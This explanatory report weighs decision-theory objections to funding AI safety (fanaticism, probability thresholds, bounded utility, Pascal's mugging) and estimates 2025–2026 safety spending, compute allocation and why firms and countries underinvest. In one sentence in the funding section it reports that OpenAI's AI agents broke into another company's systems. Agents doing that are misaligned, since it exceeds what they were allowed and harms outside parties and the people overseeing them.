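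The main argument doesn't assume that people should maximise expected value. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives is never better than saving 100 people for certain, however many lives the gamble might save. If they think a large enough gamble is better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the number of lives in both options by 100 reverses their verdict, even though the probabilities are the same and each life still counts equally. If they don't, then a one-in-a-million gamble is never better than a sure good, however small the sure good is. In that case, there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, where a trivial good at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical good at the lower one.

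Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. They may also have to reject a ranking of two options that they already know they would accept if they learned more. In *Against anti‐fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) similarly argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't be circular.

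These arguments show that every way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. They are less convincing as reasons to accept fanaticism, because the St Petersburg problem counts against it just as strongly. A middle position is that rationality permits fanaticism but doesn't require it.

Fanaticism is also a poor basis for an AI safety budget. A consistent fanatic would compare safety research with every other project that has a small chance of success, including Wilkinson's exotic computers, which offer a chance of an infinite good. The fanatic would fund safety research only if it offered the best chance of such a good.

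### Ignoring chances below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The example below applies a threshold of one in a million to two programmes, using the earlier ceiling prices for American lives and a baseline risk of 10%.

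| | Small research group | National programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Chance of success (q) | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Risk reduction (q × r) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ceiling without a threshold | $231 million | $2.31 trillion |
| Ceiling with a threshold | Nothing | $2.31 trillion |

The threshold treats the research group's chance of success as zero, so the group's expected value is zero even if future lives are counted. Without the threshold, the group would be worth over four times its cost. The threshold makes no difference to the national programme.

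A threshold also removes most of the longtermists' margin for error. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 fall in risk could be thousands of times too high and the research would still beat malaria nets. If probabilities below one in a million are treated as zero, the estimate can be only ten times too high before the research loses all its value.

So far the threshold has applied to the difference a programme makes to the probability of an outcome, but it could instead apply to the probability of the outcome. The small research group raises the chance of surviving AI from 90% to 90.00001%. Survival and catastrophe are both likely enough to count with or without the group, so a rule that ignores only improbable outcomes wouldn't reduce the group's value. The same rule would ignore the benefit of the asteroid defence that Matheny studied, because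 the catastrophe had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. It would also let us refuse Yudkowsky's mugger, whose massacre is extremely improbable. But it wouldn't let us refuse Balfour's mugger the pint, because a long future for humanity already has a 1% chance and the pint only changes that chance slightly, so we would have to ignore tiny differences in probability as well as improbable outcomes.

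Ignoring tiny differences in probability also leads to an odd result. A road safety rule that lowers every American's risk of death by one in a million saves about 330 people, and nobody would call it unlikely to work. An AI programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million gives each American the same benefit, although it will almost certainly save nobody and the road rule is almost certain to save someone. Someone who cares about each person's chances has no obvious reason to fund only the road rule.

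The main difficulty is the cut-off. In the devil's sequence, a threshold of one in a million means accepting deal 13,808 and refusing deal 13,809, though the refused deal offers a prize ten times larger at almost the same probability. Just above the threshold, a person who puts no limit on value must still give up any sure good for a chance at a large enough prize, so the rule permits bets almost as reckless as those it forbids. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post that defends a cut-off, admits that choosing one is partly arbitrary.

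A rule that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" could be one likely outcome or billions of slightly different ones, each very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the extreme ends of the range of results, except to break ties. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

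### Limiting how good an outcome can be

Another way out is *bounded utility*, which puts an upper limit on how much any outcome can count. Suppose that the utility of saving N lives is

N / (N + 8 billion)

Saving everyone alive today then scores 0.5, and no number of lives can score more than 1, so the satirist's 10⁵² descendants are worth at most twice as much as the present population. Saving one life for certain scores about one in eight billion, which is more than any gamble with a smaller chance of success can score, however many lives it could save. Under this formula, a longtermist's ceiling for safety research is at most about double the ceiling based on present people alone.

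The effect of a limit on value depends on what it limits. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a limit on the value of wealth raised what people would pay to avoid extinction. A limit on the value of additional lives has the opposite effect, because it reduces the value that extinction would destroy. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens deaths rather than promising lives, so resisting him also requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find that harder to accept, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

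The most serious problem is that the ranking of options can depend on distant events. On the formula above, saving 100 million people for certain scores 0.0123 and a 1% chance of saving 100 billion scores 0.0093, so the certain option is better. But if 100 billion good lives have already been lived in another galaxy, and we count them in the total, the certain option adds only 0.00007 and the gamble adds 0.00036, so the gamble is five times better. The ranking has reversed because of people whom nobody here can help or harm. A government using this rule would need to know about life in other galaxies before it could set its AI safety budget.

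### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

People often prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this attitude that gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. For example, a cautious person might square the probability of the better outcome.

Suppose a programme raises the chance of surviving AI from 90% to 90.1%, and a cautious donor weights outcomes by the square of their probability. If the donor is cautious about what happens to humanity, the weight on survival rises from 0.81 to 0.8118. That is an increase of 0.0018 instead of 0.001, so the programme is worth nearly twice as much as it would be without caution. If the donor is cautious about whether their own money achieves anything, the 0.001 chance that it does becomes one in a million, and the programme is worth a thousandth as much. The first kind of caution seems more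 suitable for someone who wants to protect humanity, and the second for someone who hates wasting a donation.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that weighting probabilities in this way doesn't avoid fanaticism. The weight on a tiny chance becomes much smaller but never reaches zero, so a large enough prize still justifies the gamble. Ordinary risk aversion prevents this only if it is strong enough to give utility an upper limit, which leads to strange choices even when the probabilities are moderate. In their example, a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone close enough to the upper limit of their utility would refuse to swap this for 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and one more second of misery on tails.

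Another problem is that nobody knows the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Someone who is averse to ambiguity and plans for the worst case would give the satirist's project nothing, because it might achieve nothing or cause a disaster. But most research might achieve nothing, so a rule this cautious would rule out nearly all of it.

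### Whether safety research is a mugging

Critics sometimes call the case for AI safety a Pascal's mugging because it combines a low chance of success with a huge stake. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to using the term for every argument of this kind. Serious estimates also involve far fewer lives than Yudkowsky's example of a mugging. In a *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky wrote 3↑↑↑3 on a whiteboard as the number of future lives at stake, changed it to about 10⁵⁰, and joked that this was almost the same. Yudkowsky called it "the wrongest thing I've ever heard you say". A probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ reduces the expected value of saving 10⁵⁰ lives to one life, but the probability that would do the same for 3↑↑↑3 lives is too small to write out as a decimal.

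An argument can be unsound even when its stakes are based on real research. Balfour's mugger, for example, uses published estimates of the future population. The probability and the evidence for it matter more. Surveys and experiments give some reason to think that AI is dangerous and that safety methods can work, whereas the only evidence for paying the brewery's electricity bill is the word of a stranger who wants a drink.

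The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on causes with a small chance of success to voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think voting for the public good is like paying a mugger. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 10 million and the better candidate's policies are worth $1,000 to each of 330 million people, the vote is worth an expected $33,000 to the country. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, no one would vote, even though the votes together are certain to decide the result.

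Donations work similarly. The table divides up a $10 billion programme that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 1,000, on the simple assumption that every dollar contributes equally.

| Who is deciding | Amount | Fall in the risk | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone with a dollar | $1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 |
| Ordinary donor | $1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
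| Rich donor | $10 million | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Government | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

If a threshold of one in a million is applied to each gift separately, the government should fund the whole programme, but ten million people with $1,000 each should not, even though they would pay for the same research. A rich donor would have a reason to give $11 million but none to give $9 million. It therefore makes more sense to apply the threshold to the programme, which can succeed or fail as a whole.

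The comparison with voting shows that a donor shouldn't worry about funding only a small share of a research programme. But an election will have a winner, while a fully funded programme may still have only a small chance of success. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the programme is worth funding however small that chance is.

Adding up everyone's contributions helps to distinguish these cases. Voters together are certain to decide the election, and contributors to the programme in the table together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If everybody paid every mugger, the chance of saving anyone would hardly rise, because all the muggers' promises depend on the same far-fetched story. Someone could still make a hopeless project look worthwhile by grouping it with good ones, so the group should include only contributions that depend on one another for the same result.

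In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that people can ignore small probabilities, and so resist Pascal's mugging, without giving up longtermism.

The threshold decides only whether the programme's chance counts at all. Whether to give still depends on the marginal return.

Monton also argues for ignoring small chances because people live only once and make too few big decisions for their luck to average out. Wilkinson answers that the fate of the world depends on the choices of many people, so maximising expected value can be a good shared policy. This works well for moderately small chances. If a thousand independent programmes each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

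The argument from repeated bets works badly when the probabilities are extremely small. If all eight billion people made a bet with a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of success every second for a billion years, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 in 40 trillion. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but that is a large assumption to rely on when justifying a grant. Donations to AI safety also aren't independent bets, since they all concern the same event.

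### When no unusual view is needed

The benefit to people alive today can be enough to justify a programme that reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000 or more, if the programme is cheap enough. Regulators routinely put a price on risks of this size. The reduction is also at least ten times the illustrative threshold of one in a million, so maximising expected value and ignoring chances below the threshold lead to the same decision. To achieve this reduction, the chance of success (q) has to be at least 1 in 10,000 if the baseline risk (r) is 10%, or 1 in 1,000 if it is 1%.

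| Risk reduction (q × r) | Chance of success (q) if r = 10% | Ceiling for American lives | What a supporter has to accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $2.31 trillion | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $23.1 billion | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | $2.31 billion | A threshold no higher than this |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | $2.31 million | Full weight for long shots |
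| 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 100 trillion | $2.31 | Full weight for muggings |

The last row shows the probability that Balfour's Pascal gave the brewery story, and the ceiling in that row is roughly the price of the pint.

Most of the programmes discussed so far belong near the top of the table. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI breaks even at a 1 in 65,000 chance of success, without counting future generations. The cautious guesses in the chain of five probabilities give 1 in 200,000, which is still above the threshold for ignoring small probabilities but may not justify the cost. The sceptical guesses give one in a billion, and someone who believes those can support a large programme only by counting a vast future and giving full weight to very small probabilities. The Pascal objection doesn't arise for someone who believes the generous guesses, which give a risk reduction of 3.8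 percentage points.

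## Actual spending, and how much more could be used well

The AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017 and is spending roughly $3 billion in 2026, or $4.5 billion using a higher estimate of how much safety work AI companies do. Nobody publishes a full account, so any total combines figures based on different definitions of safety.

### What the field spends now

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give about $1 billion in 2026. Including smaller funders, total philanthropic funding is roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and several of the 2026 figures are projections. The grants pay for policy work and training as well as research. About $250 million of the 2026 total comes from the OpenAI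 Foundation, whose programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

AI companies reveal much less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish how they divide their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for research and development in one week of July 2026.

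Turning that share into dollars takes some guesswork. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which put compute and infrastructure costs at $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026. At least 73% of compute spending in the first half of the year went to something other than paying customers. If all of that was research, 6% of it comes to about $1 billion a year. The true figure for compute is probably lower, because the 73% includes free users, but salaries would add to the total. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so a share of compute doesn't measure total effort.

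| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | $550 million | $1.8 billion | Research, policy, training and some work on other risks |
| Anthropic | $250 million | Up to about $1 billion | Compute only |
| OpenAI, if it also spends 6% | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Compute only |
| Governments | $100 million | No newer figure | Mostly safety institutes and research grants |

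The 2025 figure for Anthropic is also 6% of what the company spent on training its models that year, which the research group Epoch AI puts at $4.1 billion. The OpenAI row is a guess that starts from the $50 billion the company's president said it would spend on compute in 2026 and assumes half goes to research.

The government figure deserves little trust. It comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site that puts all philanthropy at $200 million, half of what Coefficient Giving alone gave in 2025.

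Companies also announce large sums for other kinds of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes tools and training for operators of essential services. Counting that money would raise the $3 billion by a third, but none of it pays for research into making AI's goals safe.

### The size of the gap

Best Practice AI's *How much is being invested globally in AI* puts the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at around $660 billion for 2026. Safety therefore gets about $1 for every $220 of infrastructure. One percent of US GDP, the level that Jones's model often supports, is about $310 billion, or a hundred times the $3 billion. (With consistent units, the model supports 1% only if the baseline risk is at least 2.6%.)

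The gap used to look far larger. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) compared Jones's results with an estimate of just over $100 million for global safety spending in 2024, and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. The gap looks smaller now partly because spending has grown and partly because the total now includes company compute and a wider range of grants.

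More money for AI safety may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That money would be spread across all causes, but if a tenth of it went to AI safety, philanthropic spending on safety would more than triple.

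Money from this source rises and falls with the value of the companies it is supposed to help keep safe. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In October, the month before Anthropic's listing, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how badly a crash in AI companies' value would hurt safety funding. One commenter suggested that it might not matter much, because money would be worth less in that world. That is plausible if a crash means dangerous AI is further away, but research groups would still have to pay salaries in the meantime.

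### Researchers are scarcer than dollars

If a researcher costs $500,000 a year with support staff and equipment, $310 billion would employ 620,000 of them. Longterm Wiki puts the number of qualified researchers at around 1,000. Even if the true number is several thousand, there would be far too few to hire next year. A field that starts at 1,000 people and doubles every year would take more than nine years to reach 620,000, and half of its members would always have less than a year's experience.

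The shortage also affects which problems get worked on. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls for people to found new safety organisations, on the grounds that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient Giving expects to give away $1 billion in a year and still has to advertise for founders, so it is probably short of people who can lead projects.

Larger budgets can also send scarce researchers in the wrong direction. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding favour unambitious research. A commenter replied that one of the field's most ambitious efforts, the attempt to understand in detail how AI models work internally, had probably done harm because its researchers could have been doing something more useful. If the commenter is right, the field gave up much more for that work than the grant money. The objection is stronger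 against a sudden hundredfold increase, because funders would have to spend the money before they knew which approaches deserved it.

The field may be able to use more than $3 billion. Expected philanthropic spending has tripled in a year, and several times the present total could pay for training, better-equipped laboratories and work that existing groups have had to turn down. If spending tripled every year, it would reach $310 billion in a little over four years. The number of good researchers is unlikely to grow nearly as fast, so the case for a very large budget depends on spending the money on something other than hiring people.

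### Buying research from machines

One thing to buy is compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model of AI research in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Researchers and compute each limit how useful the other is, because progress requires both ideas and the compute to test them. If safety research works the same way, ten times as much compute with the same researchers would produce 2.8 times as much progress, and a hundred times as much compute would produce about eight times as much. Ten times as much of both would produce ten times as much progress.

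Funders can also buy research labour in the form of AI. The automated researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for people. At that price, $1 billion buys 250 million hours of work, roughly as many as 125,000 people work in a year. If those hours were as good as human ones, the shortage of researchers would hardly matter.

AI systems can't yet do the whole job of AI research. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work as of August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). IT之家 adds that the share was below 1% in February, and that Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only 35% faster (1/0.74). The real gain is larger because Claude also helps with the rest, but the work that still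 needs people limits the total speed-up. In safety research, that work includes judging results on problems without a reliable test.

The same agents also help make AI more capable. In the week when safety used 6% of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research and development used 12%, though the two categories may overlap. If automation speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, safety researchers get more done each month but have less time before more capable AI arrives.

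Some funders already give grants in the form of compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. That is useful to a small academic group, but it wouldn't cover an experiment on a leading company's largest model. Experiments that large need compute that the company would otherwise use for something else.

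### Who gives up the compute

An AI company can take compute for safety from its customers or from the research that makes its AI more capable. Customers get less service now in the first case and wait longer for better models in the second. Gan compares the two options by how much customers lose.

In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger in each month is

(danger from use + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

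The first term is the danger of using a model of a given capability for a month, and the second is the danger of training a more capable one. Knowledge (S) reduces both, and adding ln 2 to S halves all later danger. At the company's initial 5% safety share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

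The timing of the spending matters a lot. All the rules below take compute only from customers and reduce their total service by the same amount, 11.5% of what they would have received in the 18 months before AI outperforms top experts.

| Rule | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
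| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come. Using a share of a company's compute for safety research early also takes less away from customers, because the company has less compute then and the models customers would use it on are weaker.

Returns diminish as the sacrifice grows. Giving up 11.5% of services lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points. Tripling the sacrifice to 34.5% lowers it by another 15 points, and doubling that to 69% lowers it by 6 more. At that level, it is much better to slow capability research as well, which brings the probability down to 21% instead of 30%.

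Whether the compute for a small increase should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on what happens once the company stops needing compute for capability research. If customers can use all of the freed compute at once, they lose a lot with every month that change is delayed, so they do better by giving up some service now. If they can't, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up some compute too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% of compute after the change, but it shifts easily, for example with capability research's initial share.

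All the probabilities rest on one judgement from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, that stricter safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a year's pause. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the danger from using AI instead continues at its final level, falling only as safety knowledge grows, a constant rule like the one in the table leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The advice to spend early is more believable than any of the percentages.

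Someone would also have to check that a company kept to the shares of compute it promised. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of a company that cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They propose that companies log every task their chips perform, and they think strict audits could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would still have to tell safety research from capability research, even though some projects are both.

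### Waiting for better information

One drawback of spending early is that researchers will know more later about which approaches work. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 40% chance of being based on a sound idea, and is worth $50 billion if it is and nothing if it isn't. Starting now has an expected gain of 0.4 × $50 billion − $10 billion = $10 billion. If the funder could wait three years and find out whether the idea is sound, it would pay only if it was, and the expected gain would be 0.4 × ($50 billion − $10 billion) = $16 billion.

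But if there is a chance L that the AI arrives first, waiting is worth $16 billion × (1 − L), which is less than $10 billion once L passes 37.5%. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should therefore start now, while those who expect it in thirty have a good reason to wait.

This assumes that information arrives by itself, but getting it usually takes research. If a $200 million pilot could settle the question in a year, with a 10% chance that AI arrives in the meantime, the expected gain would be $14.2 billion, more than from starting the full programme immediately. A field with many untested ideas should probably fund many pilots before it funds any $10 billion programme.

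Economists have also studied how quickly society should adopt AI. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, and Gan summarises the result as gradual adoption. Gan also cites work by Joshua Gans in which people learn about the dangers by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. The results differ because they assume the information comes from different sources. Neither is a reason to delay safety research, because people can learn about the dangers from it without exposing everyone to them.

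Lashkari suggested building this kind of learning into Jones's model, so that society would revise its safety spending and its use of AI each period based on what it had learned. A budget set that way could start small and grow quickly if the evidence became more worrying. It would still have to grow early enough to train people, because they take years to become useful.

### Why companies spend too little

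A company pays the full cost of its safety research but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and would lose all of it in a catastrophe. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points protects $1 billion of its shareholders' money. If each life is valued at $7 million, the same reduction is worth $2.3 trillion to Americans. If the research costs $5 billion, a company that cares only about its share price won't do it, even though the country would gain over 400 times the cost.

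Companies pay for safety that helps sell their products, since customers dislike AI agents that delete their files. Research that matters only in a catastrophe is the most likely to go unfunded, because customers would not survive to complain. Competition makes this worse, because a company that moves compute to safety may fall behind a less careful rival. Gan's model leaves out that pressure. It has a single company with no aims of its own, and it represents the rival as a 12-month limit on delay.

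Some companies do more for safety than their profits require. Gan notes that Anthropic reports delaying releases so that safety measures could keep up. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. A group of leading researchers has asked for much more, at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026 commits them to monitoring and audits but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

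### Why countries spend too little

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Shulman and Thornley's hypothetical $1 trillion measure is worth the money to a nation only if others share the cost, so without an agreement no nation would build it. If nations split the cost in proportion to their output, the United States would pay about $250 billion for a $646 billion benefit, and other nations would get a similar return.

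When a programme can be any size, countries may still fund some of it alone, but less than would be best for the world. In the earlier example of cheap research with exponential returns, the best budget for the United States is $54 billion, counting only benefits to Americans. At that point, another dollar buys safety worth one dollar to Americans and about four dollars to the whole world. Counting everyone's benefits raises the best budget to $68 billion. Cooperation matters far more with logarithmic returns, where counting everyone raises the best budget from $167 billion to about $670 billion.

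Smaller countries have even less reason to contribute. Once the United States has spent its $54 billion, a country with an eighth of US output gets about 12 cents' worth of safety from another dollar, so it does better to spend nothing and benefit from US spending.

A tax could make companies contribute whether or not they want to. As Gan notes, Jones asks on the last page of his paper whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should fund safety research. If half of the $660 billion for AI infrastructure is spent on chips, a 1% tax would raise $3.3 billion a year, enough to double today's safety spending. Raising 1% of US GDP this way would take a tax of about 94%, even if companies kept buying as many chips as before.

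The tax would also make compute more expensive for safety researchers, unless the government gave them a rebate. And it would do little to change the behaviour of a developer who sees no danger. Gan cites a model in which taxes are not enough because developers disagree about the risk. A modest chip tax is therefore better for raising research money than for making reckless companies careful.
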